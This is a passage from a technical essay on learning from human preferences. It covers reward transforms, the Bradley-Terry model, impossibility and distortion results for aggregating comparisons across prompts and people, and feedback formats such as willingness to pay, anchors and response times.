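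The log-sigmoid reward gives one way to choose the units. If judgements of the two qualities are independent, the sum of the transformed rewards is the log-probability that the answer is good in both respects. Wang and colleagues compare an answer that beats the reference 90 per cent of the time on each quality with one that does so 45 per cent of the time on one and 99 per cent on the other. The raw scores have equal totals. The total transformed reward is higher for the balanced answer, because its probability of being good in both respects is 0.81, about 1.8 times the other answer's 0.4455.

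### Azar's general objective

The transformation can also be an explicit part of the objective. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, start from choice probabilities instead of scores, and maximise

average of Ψ(P(judge prefers y to y′)) − β × (divergence from the starting model).

Here y comes from the policy being trained, its opponent y′ comes from a fixed policy, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. The solution weights each answer by exp(average Ψ/β), where the average is over that answer's opponents.

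If Ψ(p) is the log-odds of p and the Bradley-Terry model holds, an answer's average is its score minus a constant. The objective then has the same solution as penalised training on the raw scores and as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Wang and colleagues' reward corresponds to Ψ(p) = log p with the reference answer as the only opponent. The next table shows the factor by which a higher win rate against a single opponent multiplies an answer's weight when β = 1.

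| Ψ(p) | From 10% to 50% | From 99% to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of p | 9 | 10 |
| log p | 5 | 1.01 |
| p | 1.5 | 1.01 |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues recommend the last row, which they call identity preference optimisation, because log-odds have no upper limit. If A wins all three of its recorded comparisons with B, the estimated log-odds are infinite, and the trained model never produces B, however strong the penalty. A would win all three 51 per cent of the time even if its true win rate were 80 per cent. With Ψ(p) = p, the gap between two answers can't exceed 1, so the penalty still has an effect. They think reward models are less prone to this problem than DPO, since in practice the fitted scores stay finite.

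This objective doesn't require the judge to have a utility. But if she has none, Ψ can affect even the order of the answers. Suppose two opponents are equally common. One answer beats each of them 75 per cent of the time, and another beats one 50 per cent of the time and the other 95 per cent. The first answer has the higher average win rate, 75 per cent against 72.5, but the second has the higher average log-odds, 1.47 against 1.10.

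### Bounded rewards

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use σ(r(y) − r_ref) itself as the reward, averaged over several reference answers, in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. This is the reward model's estimate of how often an answer beats a reference answer, so using it as the reward amounts to choosing Ψ(p) = p. They wanted to limit the size of rewards because very large ones destabilise the critic, a second network that predicts rewards. Proximal policy optimisation, a common training method, relies on this network.

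They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with different versions of the reward and compared its answers with the starting model's, adjusting for length.

| Reward | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Standardised by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Log-sigmoid, as in Wang and colleagues | 47.6% |
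| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

At any moment in training, all five rewards rank the answers to a prompt in the same order, so best-of-n would choose the same answer under each. Standardising and rescaling are both positive affine transformations, and the difference between them presumably comes from the unit, which determines how much the penalty counts.

The poor result for the log-sigmoid reward doesn't directly contradict Wang and colleagues, because this comparison used a single, very weak penalty. The log-sigmoid is also bounded only from above, so a very bad answer can still get a very large negative reward.

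The sigmoid made less difference with GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a final win rate of about 62 per cent with the sigmoid and 52 per cent without it. A Qwen model did slightly better without it, at 84 per cent compared with 81. Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the absence of a critic. Standardising also limits extreme scores, since no advantage can exceed 2 in groups of five, the size used here. Even with a critic, the sigmoid did little to raise the best win rate reached during training. Its main benefit was keeping the win rate high for longer, so developers could be less precise about when to stop.

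## What goes wrong when gains are added across prompts or people?

To choose the best of several answers to one prompt, we need only their order. But developers train a single model to answer many prompts for many people, and a change that improves some answers often makes others worse. To decide whether the change is worthwhile, we must weigh gains for some prompts or people against losses for others, and comparisons within one prompt don't put them on a common scale.

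### A separate transformation for each prompt

Suppose a judge compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt. If u(x, y) is her utility for answer y to prompt x, her comparisons also fit every utility of the form

v(x, y) = fₓ(u(x, y)),

where each prompt x has its own strictly increasing function fₓ. This class is larger than the monotone transformations of u, which apply the same function to every prompt. A common function would at least preserve the order of answers to different prompts, but separate functions need not.

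Suppose a user asks two models whether two medicines are safe to take together and, in a second prompt, asks for a birthday greeting. Model 1 gives correct advice but writes a clumsy greeting. Model 2 makes a dangerous error about the medicines but writes a polished greeting. The judge prefers Model 1's advice and Model 2's greeting, so each model wins one comparison.

| Utilities that fit both comparisons | Gain from correct advice | Gain from a polished greeting | Better model |
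|---|---|---|---|
| Health matters more | 100 | 1 | Model 1 |
| Style matters more | 1 | 100 | Model 2 |

Her comparisons are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them that it would be absurd to value style more here. We know that only because we know how much harm bad medical advice can do.

A training method has to weigh gains on different prompts against each other anyway. With two answers per prompt, GRPO ignores the size of the gap between their rewards, so it treats the dangerous error and the clumsy greeting as equally important. Counting wins can do worse, by favoring the model with the smaller total gain. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, one model corrects a medical error, a gain of 100, and another makes two small improvements worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons.

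### An impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method can avoid this problem if its only data are comparisons between answers to the same prompt. However many comparisons such a method receives, there is some set of available models, and some preference over them, for which it fails to choose the most preferred model.

The proof uses two models that differ on only two prompts, like the ones above, and two developers who agree about which answer to each prompt is better but disagree about which prompt matters more. One developer prefers Model 1 overall and the other prefers Model 2. Both would label every pair of answers the same way, so a method that uses only the labels must choose the same model for both, and one of them gets the model they like less.

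They also work out what we could learn if a developer compared whole models. A model gives each prompt a lottery over answers, so the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms apply with little change. A developer who satisfies them ranks models by the sum, over prompts, of the average reward r(x, y). Another reward function r′ ranks all models in the same way exactly when

r′(x, y) = a·r(x, y) + b(x), with a positive.

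All prompts share the unit a, but each prompt has its own zero b(x). The zeros don't affect the choice of model, because every model has to answer every prompt and b(x) adds the same amount to every model's total.

The zeros do matter if a developer chooses among prompts, for instance when selecting training data from a pool of answers to many prompts. A Bradley-Terry fit does not determine the zeros, but *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) found that they carry useful information in real reward models. The study used each of six reward models to select the top-scoring 30 per cent of answers to 378 prompts. On a scale from 0 to 4, people had given the selected answers average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for the whole pool. The study then subtracted from each score the average score of other answers to the same prompt. This preserved every ranking within a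 prompt, but the average rating of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The two largest falls were for models trained on pairwise comparisons. Presumably a network that scores all prompts gives similar scores to similar answers, even when the prompts differ.

Developers can also train reward models to give scores that are comparable across prompts. In another experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one reward model to match each prompt's average rating and another without that target. The model with the target chose answers rated about 0.12 points higher, but it ranked slightly fewer pairs correctly within prompts (75.3 per cent against 76.1). *WildReward* (2026) reports that conventional reward models compare poorly across prompts, and trains its model on a single scale of user satisfaction instead. But in the 378-prompt test, that model chose answers with an average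 rating of 3.24, no better than the others.

Choosing a better zero point for each prompt's utility scale would not help us choose between Model 1 and Model 2, because that choice depends on the sizes of the utility differences within each prompt.

### How much can we lose by knowing only the order?

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) measures how bad the wrong choice can be, which the impossibility theorem doesn't show. It treats prompts as voters and strategies as candidates. A strategy is a way of answering that the model has already learned, such as replying directly or checking each step. Further training only determines which strategy the model uses for which prompts. The model can't tell all prompts apart, so it has to use the same strategy for many of them, much as the voters in a district share one representative.

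Here is a version of their example with specific numbers, in which the model can't distinguish three prompts.

| | Direct strategy | Shortcut | Careful strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility on prompt 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Utility on prompt 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Utility on prompt 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total utility | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Borda points | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The Borda count is a voting rule that here gives a strategy 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second and 0 for each last. It selects the direct strategy, although the careful one has the highest total utility. The careful strategy loses because it never comes first. But if its utility were only 0.1 on each prompt, the rankings would be the same and its total would be 0.3. No rule that uses only the rankings can choose correctly in both cases.

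A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. Zhao and colleagues prove that the distortion of any method grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. This assumes that prompts far outnumber both the strategies and the kinds of prompt the model can tell apart.

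The argument is simplest if the model can't tell any prompts apart. Suppose there are 100 strategies. We divide the prompts into ten equal groups, so that group 1 ranks strategy 1 first, group 2 ranks strategy 2 first, and so on, with the other strategies always in the same order. A method may choose strategies at random, but it must give at least one of the first ten a probability of 10 per cent or less. Suppose that is strategy 7. The rankings allow the following utilities, apart from tiny differences to break ties:

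- Prompts in group 7 value strategy 7 at 1 and all others at 0.
- All other prompts value every strategy at 0.01.

Always using strategy 7 would give an average utility of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. The method gets at most 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019, about a sixth as much. With m strategies and √m groups, the same argument gives a factor of about √m/2. Zhao and colleagues extend this to models that can tell some prompts apart by showing that we can choose groups that stay thoroughly mixed however the prompts are sorted.

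### Does noise remove the loss?

Zhao and colleagues also consider a judge who makes errors and chooses a over b with probability

u(a) / (u(a) + u(b)).

In a Bradley-Terry model whose score is the logarithm of the utility, choice frequencies determine only the ratio of two utilities. Utilities of 0.9 and 0.3 give the same frequency, 75 per cent, as 0.009 and 0.003. Each prompt therefore has its own unit of utility, and the distortion can grow in proportion to the number of strategies.

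Suppose each of m strategies works well on an equal share of the prompts and is nearly worthless on the rest. Any method must give some strategy a probability of at most 1/m. If only the prompts where that strategy works have much at stake, the method gets about 1/m of the achievable utility. The loss is larger than without noise because the square-root bound holds even if the utilities on each prompt add up to 1, which limits how much the stakes can vary.

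This result depends on adding u rather than its logarithm. If the Bradley-Terry scores are the utilities and the noise is the same for every prompt, we can use the frequencies to measure all gaps in one unit and choose the best model. We can't tell from the form of the noise alone whether to add u or its logarithm.

The size of the distortion also depends on where we put the zero. If we add 1 to every utility in the example with 100 strategies, the averages become 1.109 and 1.019. Their difference is still 0.09, but their ratio falls from 5.7 to 1.09. A distortion of 5.7 is therefore meaningful only if zero stands for something definite, such as a worthless answer.

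The assumption that further training only selects among existing strategies may also be wrong. Zhao and colleagues support it with evidence from early 2025, such as gains in reasoning after reinforcement learning on a single example. If training can also create strategies, their theorem doesn't apply directly, though developers may still face trade-offs between prompts. The loss shrinks as a model gets better at recognising which strategy suits each prompt, and a model that always recognised this would need only the order.

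### Why reasoning might suffer more

Zhao and colleagues think this problem helps explain why training on human preferences worked well for instruction following and safety but less well for reasoning. A model that reasons well often backtracks, which means it rechecks an earlier step and tries again. This lengthens answers to easy problems for no benefit but can correct the answer to a hard one. Backtracking therefore resembles the careful strategy in the table, which is slightly worse on most prompts and much better on a few. In instruction following, a judge can more often see what she wants in the answer in front of her.

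To test this, they took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and found two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human judge, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases, whether its instructions were detailed or minimal. In a separate analysis of answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, most of the backtracking served no purpose.

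Both answers in each pair were correct, so the test left out the cases where backtracking prevents an error and would presumably win. It therefore confirms that backtracking is a slight disadvantage on many prompts, but doesn't measure its benefit on the others. The test also didn't include training a model on these labels, so we don't know how much reasoning the model would have lost.

### A separate scale for each person

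The same ambiguity arises between people. If we know only how each person ranks the answers, we can apply a different increasing function to each person's utilities without changing anyone's ranking.

A common unit is harder to find for people than for prompts. A developer can compare two models that do well on different prompts, and enough such comparisons put all prompts on one scale. Suppose Ann and Bo each compare lotteries, so that we know each one's utility up to a choice of unit and zero. We still cannot tell from their choices how large Ann's unit is compared with Bo's. Whitfill and Slocum avoid this problem by using only the developer's preferences.

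Adding Bradley-Terry gaps across people would give careful people more weight. The gaps are measured in units of the noise in each person's choices, and that unit is smaller for careful people, so their gaps are larger, as in the experiment with rotated bars.

Some ways of combining utilities need more comparability than others. Suppose we know each group's utilities only up to an added constant. Adding 5 to all of one group's utilities doesn't change the ranking of answers by average utility, but it may change the ranking by the utility of the worst-off group. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums give the same ranking for all utilities that fit the choices. They choose the average across users because any other weights would need a justification.

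### What pooled comparisons compute

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people and fit one score per answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that if all pairs are equally common, these scores rank the answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count here is its average rate of winning against the other answers, which gives the same order as counting points.

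The best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted average win rate equal to its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the answer with the higher score must also win more often. In the earlier example, the judge usually chose A over B, but varying attention put B above A because B won 64 per cent of its comparisons on average and A won 60 per cent.

If people make no errors, an answer's Borda count is also the average of its percentiles in their individual rankings. Pooling therefore puts each person's ranking on a scale where every step has the same size. We used the same scale in the first section to construct a utility from a ranking.

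Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Suppose 80 per cent of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American subsidy for poorer students. If the information lowers the utility of each of these users by 1 unit and raises that of each of the others by 10, including it raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But 80 per cent of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so training removes it. The comparisons don't contain the figures 1 and 10. We believe the poorer students have more at stake because we know what a grant can do for them.

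The Borda count gives the same order as average utility if individual valuations vary around the average in the same way for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, without such an assumption, no method can always recover even the order of the average utilities from anonymous comparisons. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue that when people differ in hidden ways, ternary preferences are needed, such as one person's ranking of three answers.

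The Borda count also depends on which answers we include. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two types of people are equally common and value three answers as follows.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second type | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Answer 2 has the highest average. Direct preference optimisation, which also follows the Borda count, ranks answer 2 above answer 1 when answer 3 makes up 2 per cent of the sampled answers. At 4 per cent, it ranks answer 1 above answer 2. This reversal occurs even with unlimited comparisons.

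Borda counts can also favour compromises too much. Shirali and colleagues imagine one group that loves long summaries, an equally large one that loves short summaries, and a third that mildly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average utility but the highest Borda count. In the example with three strategies, by contrast, a compromise had the highest total but did not win the Borda count.

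### The worst case across people

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates the distortion that disagreement between people can cause. It assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, which already puts people on a common scale. It also assumes that each person follows a Bradley-Terry model, choosing a over b with probability σ(k(u(a) − u(b))), where σ is the logistic function and a larger k means fewer errors.

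Suppose k is 10. About 4.8 per cent of people value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0. Everyone else values A at 0 and all other answers at 0.01. The average utility of A is then 0.048, about five times the 0.0095 average for each other answer. But in every pair, each answer is chosen exactly half the time, because the first group almost always chooses A and everyone else chooses A 47.5 per cent of the time. If each person makes only one comparison, the data are indistinguishable from coin flips, and no method can do better than guess which answer is A.

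When there are many answers, the distortion of any method that uses one comparison per person is at least

(k/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵏ) / (1 − e⁻ᵏ).

Gölz and colleagues also prove that the distortion of the Borda count is at most the square of this number.

| k | How often people choose an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Minimum distortion for any method | Upper bound for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
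| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

Noise helps because the logistic curve is nearly straight for small differences in utility. If it were completely straight, an answer's average win rate would rise in proportion to its average utility, and pooled comparisons would identify the best answer. But the curve flattens for large differences, so a very strong preference affects the win rate less than its strength warrants. As people make fewer errors, more of their preferences fall on the flat part of the curve.

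Asking each person several questions could help, because a method could then use data on which answers the same person chooses. But the lower bound still applies to any method that rarely selects an answer that loses to every other answer.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum distortion. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats more than half the time. The standard method fits a reward model and then maximises it, and its distortion can grow exponentially with k if the trained model must stay close to its starting point. The reward model fits the most frequently compared pairs best, and it may misjudge a rarely compared pair whose two answers are the only real options for the trained model.

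Gölz and colleagues point out that the Chatbot Arena leaderboard uses the same kind of fit. In the worst case, its top model could therefore be much less useful on average than a model ranked below it.

### Are the trade-offs serious in practice?

These bounds describe the worst case, and measured losses are often smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated one choice per person from real ratings of four coffees. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the group it served worst. A method that could treat groups differently reduced this to 1.08. The test had only four options, so it couldn't reproduce the worst case, which requires many options.

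For prompts, Whitfill and Slocum compared two training methods, one of which also used the amounts people said they would pay for a better answer. The methods chose the same model in 353 of 401 cases, so using these amounts changed the choice about one time in eight, though the models differed on only three prompts. In an ordinary training run, the loss ended higher than it started on 27 of 100 test examples, so training does sacrifice some examples for others.

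Choice frequencies wouldn't help with the medicines and the greeting, because a careful judge would pick the correct advice and the polished greeting nearly every time.

We could also ask the judge to compare answers to different prompts. Sun and colleagues favour this because answers to different prompts tend to differ more in value, which makes labelling errors rarer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges label about 67 per cent of pairs correctly if the differences in value have a standard deviation of 1, and about 78 per cent if it is 2. Such comparisons also identify the utility up to one monotone transformation shared by all prompts, instead of a separate one for each prompt.

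Ranking responses to different prompts in a single order is sometimes enough to determine which of two gains is larger. Suppose the judge ranks the correct medical advice first, then the polished greeting, the clumsy greeting and the dangerous advice. The gap between the two greetings lies inside the gap between the two pieces of advice, so correcting the advice is the larger improvement under every monotone transformation. If neither gap contained the other, the order would not determine which was larger.

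The judge also has to understand what we are asking. If we ask whether a greeting is better than a piece of medical advice, she may compare how well each does its job. She could then rank a perfect greeting above adequate advice, even though she cares far more about the advice. To learn whether improving the greeting or improving the advice matters more to her, we would have to ask which improvement she would rather have.

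## What kinds of feedback would fix the scale?

To learn whether a judge cares more about correct medical advice or a polished greeting, we could ask her how much each improvement is worth. Developers have mostly avoided such questions. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues trained systems by asking people to compare short clips of behaviour instead of scoring them, because comparisons are easier to make and more consistent.

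Both reasons concern effort and noise. More labels can average out noise, but they can't supply information that the questions don't elicit. The case for comparisons therefore depends on how difficult and noisy the alternatives are, and on whether the numbers they produce measure what training needs.

### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers to pick the better of two answers and state the most they would happily pay to get it instead of the worse one. If w is the sum for moving from answer y to answer y′, the reward model minimises the average of

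(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)².

This treats the sum as a difference in utility, which is right if an extra dollar is always worth the same to the judge. *Preference Regression* (Caradonna, 2023) shows that this requires three conditions. Adding the same amount of money to two options must never change which she prefers, more money must always be better, and enough money must make up for any worse option. Her utility is then unique up to an added constant. The zero can still differ between prompts, but the unit is the same, so the sums can determine the trade-offs that comparisons within a prompt leave open.

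Caradonna also describes a test. If the judge would pay $2 to move from C to B and $3 to move from B to A, she should pay $5 to move from C to A. A judge can rank the three answers consistently and still fail this test, in which case the amounts she would pay aren't utility differences.

Linearity is plausible for a few dollars but less plausible for an error that could kill someone. An older proposal, which Caradonna traces to Smith in 1961 and Savage in 1971, is to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize. For someone who maximises average utility, each extra percentage point of chance adds the same utility.

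Five labellers gave Whitfill and Slocum more than 25,000 judgements, and reported that stating a sum added 6 to 10 per cent to the time each one took. One labeller valued a list of common data structures at 6.34 when the alternative was a spreadsheet error code. In another judgement, the more formal of two accurate explanations of "nuclear family" was valued at 0.13. On a small set of shared items, the labellers agreed about 67 per cent of the time.

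The labellers stated sums but didn't actually pay them, though Whitfill and Slocum cite a meta-analysis to argue that stated and real sums are not very different. If people exaggerated everything by the same factor, only the unit would change, but they might exaggerate more about safety than about style. The labellers were also valuing answers to other people's questions, so someone who takes neither medicine has to guess what correct advice is worth to someone who takes both.

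To combine sums from different labellers, Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's sums by their standard deviation. This stops generous or wealthy labellers from dominating. But each training item had only one labeller, so the division also shrinks the sums of anyone who happened to see more important prompts.

A model trained on the sums predicted held-out sums with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained only on the order. The sums therefore contain learnable information that the order lacks. But the test favours the first model, because it measures how well both models predict sums, and only the first was trained on them.

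Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the sums contradict the Bradley-Terry model because their distribution has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve. This is weak evidence, because the model describes how judgements of a single pair vary and makes no assumption about how the average gap varies from pair to pair.

### Does training on the sums help?

Whitfill and Slocum ran three experiments with direct preference optimisation, comparing the usual version with one that fits the sums. The first is the three-prompt comparison from the last section, in which labellers also said which of the two whole models they preferred. Training on the order favoured the right model in 83.3 per cent of cases, and training on the sums did so in 90.3 per cent. The two versions disagreed in 48 of the 401 cases. In those 48, the sums gave an acceptable choice 44 times and the order 16 times, with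 both choices counted as acceptable when the labeller had no preference.

This is the most direct evidence that the sums help, because the labellers chose between models. However, Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several set-ups and expanded the one that looked promising, which tends to exaggerate an effect.

In the second experiment, a reward model replaced the labellers, and its scores were treated as the truth. Training on the exact gaps between scores led to an average score 50 per cent higher than training on only their order, and 2,000 steps with the gaps did better than more than 14,000 without them. The sums people give contain errors that these gaps did not, so they would probably help less.

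The third experiment used the real sums to train a language model with 7 billion parameters.

| Measure | Trained on the order | Trained on the sums |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ranked correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated sum | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

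Giving up some style for substance is what we would hope for if the labellers care more about substance. But both versions ranked pairs barely better than a coin flip, and the results depended heavily on the penalty. With a penalty a tenth as strong, the figures in the first row became 50 and 65 per cent, and with a penalty 2.5 times as strong, both fell to 34 per cent. The two versions also use different loss functions, so the sums may not explain the whole difference. Training on sums shuffled at random among the pairs would help to separate the effect of the sums from that of the loss functions.

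### Two thresholds

We could also ask about one answer at a time, for example whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, call such thresholds anchors. They assume that valuations of each answer follow a bell curve with its own mean r and standard deviation s. The probability that someone prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is then

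Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Adding a constant to every mean leaves this unchanged, and so does multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number.

Fang and colleagues conclude that comparisons can't identify the means and standard deviations. Their proof concerns only the zero and the unit, but the problem is worse when a prompt has few answers. If 76 per cent of people prefer one answer to another, its mean could be higher by 1, with both standard deviations equal to 1, or by 2.24, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. Changing the unit can't turn one of these solutions into the other.

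Two thresholds, τ₁ and a higher one τ₂, resolve this. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to the shares of people who place the answer above each threshold. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84 per cent of people place an answer above the lower threshold and 50 per cent place it above the higher one, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the answer's mean and standard deviation are both 1. If the shares for another answer are 69 and 50 per cent, its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is 2.

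The thresholds give all prompts the same zero and unit, provided that judges mean the same thing by "good" for a greeting as for medical advice. If a judge grades each answer against what she expects for that kind of prompt, the prompts no longer share a scale.

A threshold question is still a comparison between an answer and a standard, and the magnitudes come from the bell curve. Bond and Lang's happiness example used the same calculation, with the boundaries between replies at 0 and 1, so their objection applies here too. Applying the same increasing transformation to the valuations and the thresholds leaves every label unchanged, but it can reverse the order of two means whenever the spreads differ.

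In the experiments, AI models supplied the threshold labels. Fang and colleagues scored answers with an existing reward model or with DeepSeek models acting as judges, then cut the scores at two points. After training on the MultiPref dataset, anchored versions of a 3-billion-parameter model ranked 78 to 82 per cent of pairs correctly on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 73 per cent for the bell-curve model without anchors and 72 per cent for Bradley-Terry. On another benchmark, PPE-P, Bradley-Terry scored 59.3 per cent, slightly higher than one of the anchored versions, which scored 58.2.

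The anchored models also held up better in reinforcement learning, where reward hacking soon set in with the unanchored bell-curve model. But the anchors add another judge's opinions as well as a scale. Training a Bradley-Terry model on the same labels would show how much of the gain comes from those opinions.

### Ratings and graded preferences

Ratings from 1 to 9 may not fix the scale, even though they look like magnitudes, because the steps between them may be unequal. Whitfill and Slocum raise a different objection, that an answer rated 1 out of 5 isn't a fifth as good as one rated 5. That standard is stricter than training needs, since averages require equal steps but not a meaningful zero.

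*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model that gives each answer a probability for every score from 1 to 9. Training makes the preferred answer likely to get the higher score, which depends only on the order of the nine scores. But the final reward is the average score, and averaging treats the steps between scores as equal. As in the earlier example of two batches of answers, replacing the scores by their square roots can reverse the order of two averages.

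Using the most probable score instead would avoid the assumption, but it produced many ties and reduced performance by 8.7 to 17.5 per cent.

The method can also use labels of good, normal and bad, which steer scores towards 7 to 9, 4 to 6 and 1 to 3 respectively. When AI supplied most of the labels, average results on four benchmarks changed by −0.3 to +0.7 points, depending on model size. More careful manual labels for role-playing conversations gave gains of 1.1 and 2.1 points in two tests. Training also pushes scores towards the ends of their ranges, so the distance between a good answer and a bad one partly reflects the training rule.

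Kaiser and Lepinteur used sliders to find out how far apart people take the points on a life-satisfaction scale to be. Developers could ask annotators the same question about the scale they use to rate answers, to check the size of the steps between ratings.

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They note that careful human ratings are hard to collect in large numbers and AI ratings are often poor, so models trained on ratings alone tend to perform worse. Training one model on both comparisons and ratings made it more resistant to reward hacking. But its comparison score alone worked about as well as the average of its comparison and rating scores, so the ratings may have helped the model recognise good answers without supplying a useful scale.

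Graded comparisons require less from annotators than ratings do. In MultiPref, annotators said whether each preference was slight or clear. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) assumes only that an annotator's clear preferences reflect larger utility gaps than the same person's slight ones. Its method ranks the gaps and fits utilities to that ranking. A complete ranking of the gaps between enough items would fix the utility up to the choice of unit and zero, as Suppes and Winet's exchanges do, but two grades give only a coarse ranking. The method's accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark was 0.6 points higher than Bradley-Terry's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

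Ranking the gaps by how many of four annotators agreed raised accuracy by 3.0 points, but agreement doesn't measure how strongly any annotator prefers an answer.

Survey researchers have tried giving people a budget of credits to spend on votes. In quadratic voting, v votes on an issue cost v² credits. If each vote is worth i to someone and each credit is worth k, she maximises i·v − k·v² by casting i/(2k) votes, so her votes are proportional to how much she cares. Cavaillé, Chen and Van Der Straeten (2022), in *Who Cares?*, found that this separated intense from weak political preferences more consistently than rating scales did, as measured by behaviour in simplified real-world tasks. With a budget for improvements, our judge would have to weigh the medical advice against the greeting, though her unit would still not be comparable with anyone else's.

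### Response times

People usually decide faster when one option is much better, so a developer could get evidence of how strong a preference is by recording how long each choice takes, without asking anything more. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) begins with the problem that choice frequencies can be misleading even about the order of two options. A judge might choose x over y 60 per cent of the time although y is better for her on average, if she usually leans slightly towards x but sometimes strongly favours y.

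A person may choose x more often than y even though y is better for her on average, if her preferences for y are stronger when they occur. Response times can rule this out, because strong preferences for y would produce fast choices of y. If she has chosen x at least as often as y by every possible deadline, x must be at least as good on average. This holds for any pattern of noise, provided that larger differences in utility always lead to faster choices.

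If the noise is symmetric, response times also give some information about distances. Suppose the judge chooses z over x 80 per cent of the time, and z's lead over x averages d. The lead falls below 0 in 20 per cent of cases, so by symmetry it exceeds 2d in another 20 per cent. Those cases are the fastest quarter of her choices of z, so the 25th-percentile response time for those choices corresponds to a lead of exactly 2d. The relevant percentile depends on the choice frequency, but in every case a shorter time at that percentile means a larger lead.

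Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times to infer the order of items the judge has never compared. The same reasoning would let us rank the gaps between different pairs, and with enough items that ranking fixes the utility up to a unit and a zero. But we would need many timed choices for every pair.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, get magnitudes from a more specific model. The judge accumulates noisy evidence at a rate equal to the difference in reward, r, and decides when the total reaches a or −a. Count a choice of the first answer as 1 and a choice of the second as −1. Then

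average choice / average time = r/a.

If a is 1, a judge chooses the better answer 99.995 per cent of the time when r is 5 and practically always when r is 10. We could hardly distinguish these cases by her choices alone, but she takes twice as long when r is 5. Response times could therefore measure large gaps even for a judge who almost never errs.

A cautious judge has a larger a, so without knowing a we learn each person's rewards only in that person's own unit. We also have to subtract reading time from the total time. If two decisions take one and two seconds after 40 seconds of reading, the total times differ by only about 2 per cent, and reading times vary with the text.

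Like choice frequencies, speed may also reflect how visible a difference is instead of how much it matters.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) combines response times with choices when an algorithm selects the questions. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows in theory that adding response times lets a reward model adapt to new kinds of people when choices alone are not enough.

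Sawarni and colleagues found large gains in accuracy, but they simulated every response time from their own model. Kaufmann and colleagues also used simulated times, and matched Bradley-Terry with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. But their method did poorly with the real times in MultiPref. They suspect that those times were uninformative because annotators were also grading and explaining their preferences.

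### Lotteries over answers

Lotteries over a language model's answers seem to be untried. Whitfill and Slocum mention them as future work. To compare gains on different prompts, we could start from a model that does badly on both the medicines and the greeting, and offer the judge a choice:

- the polished greeting for certain
- a small chance of the correct medical advice, and otherwise no improvement

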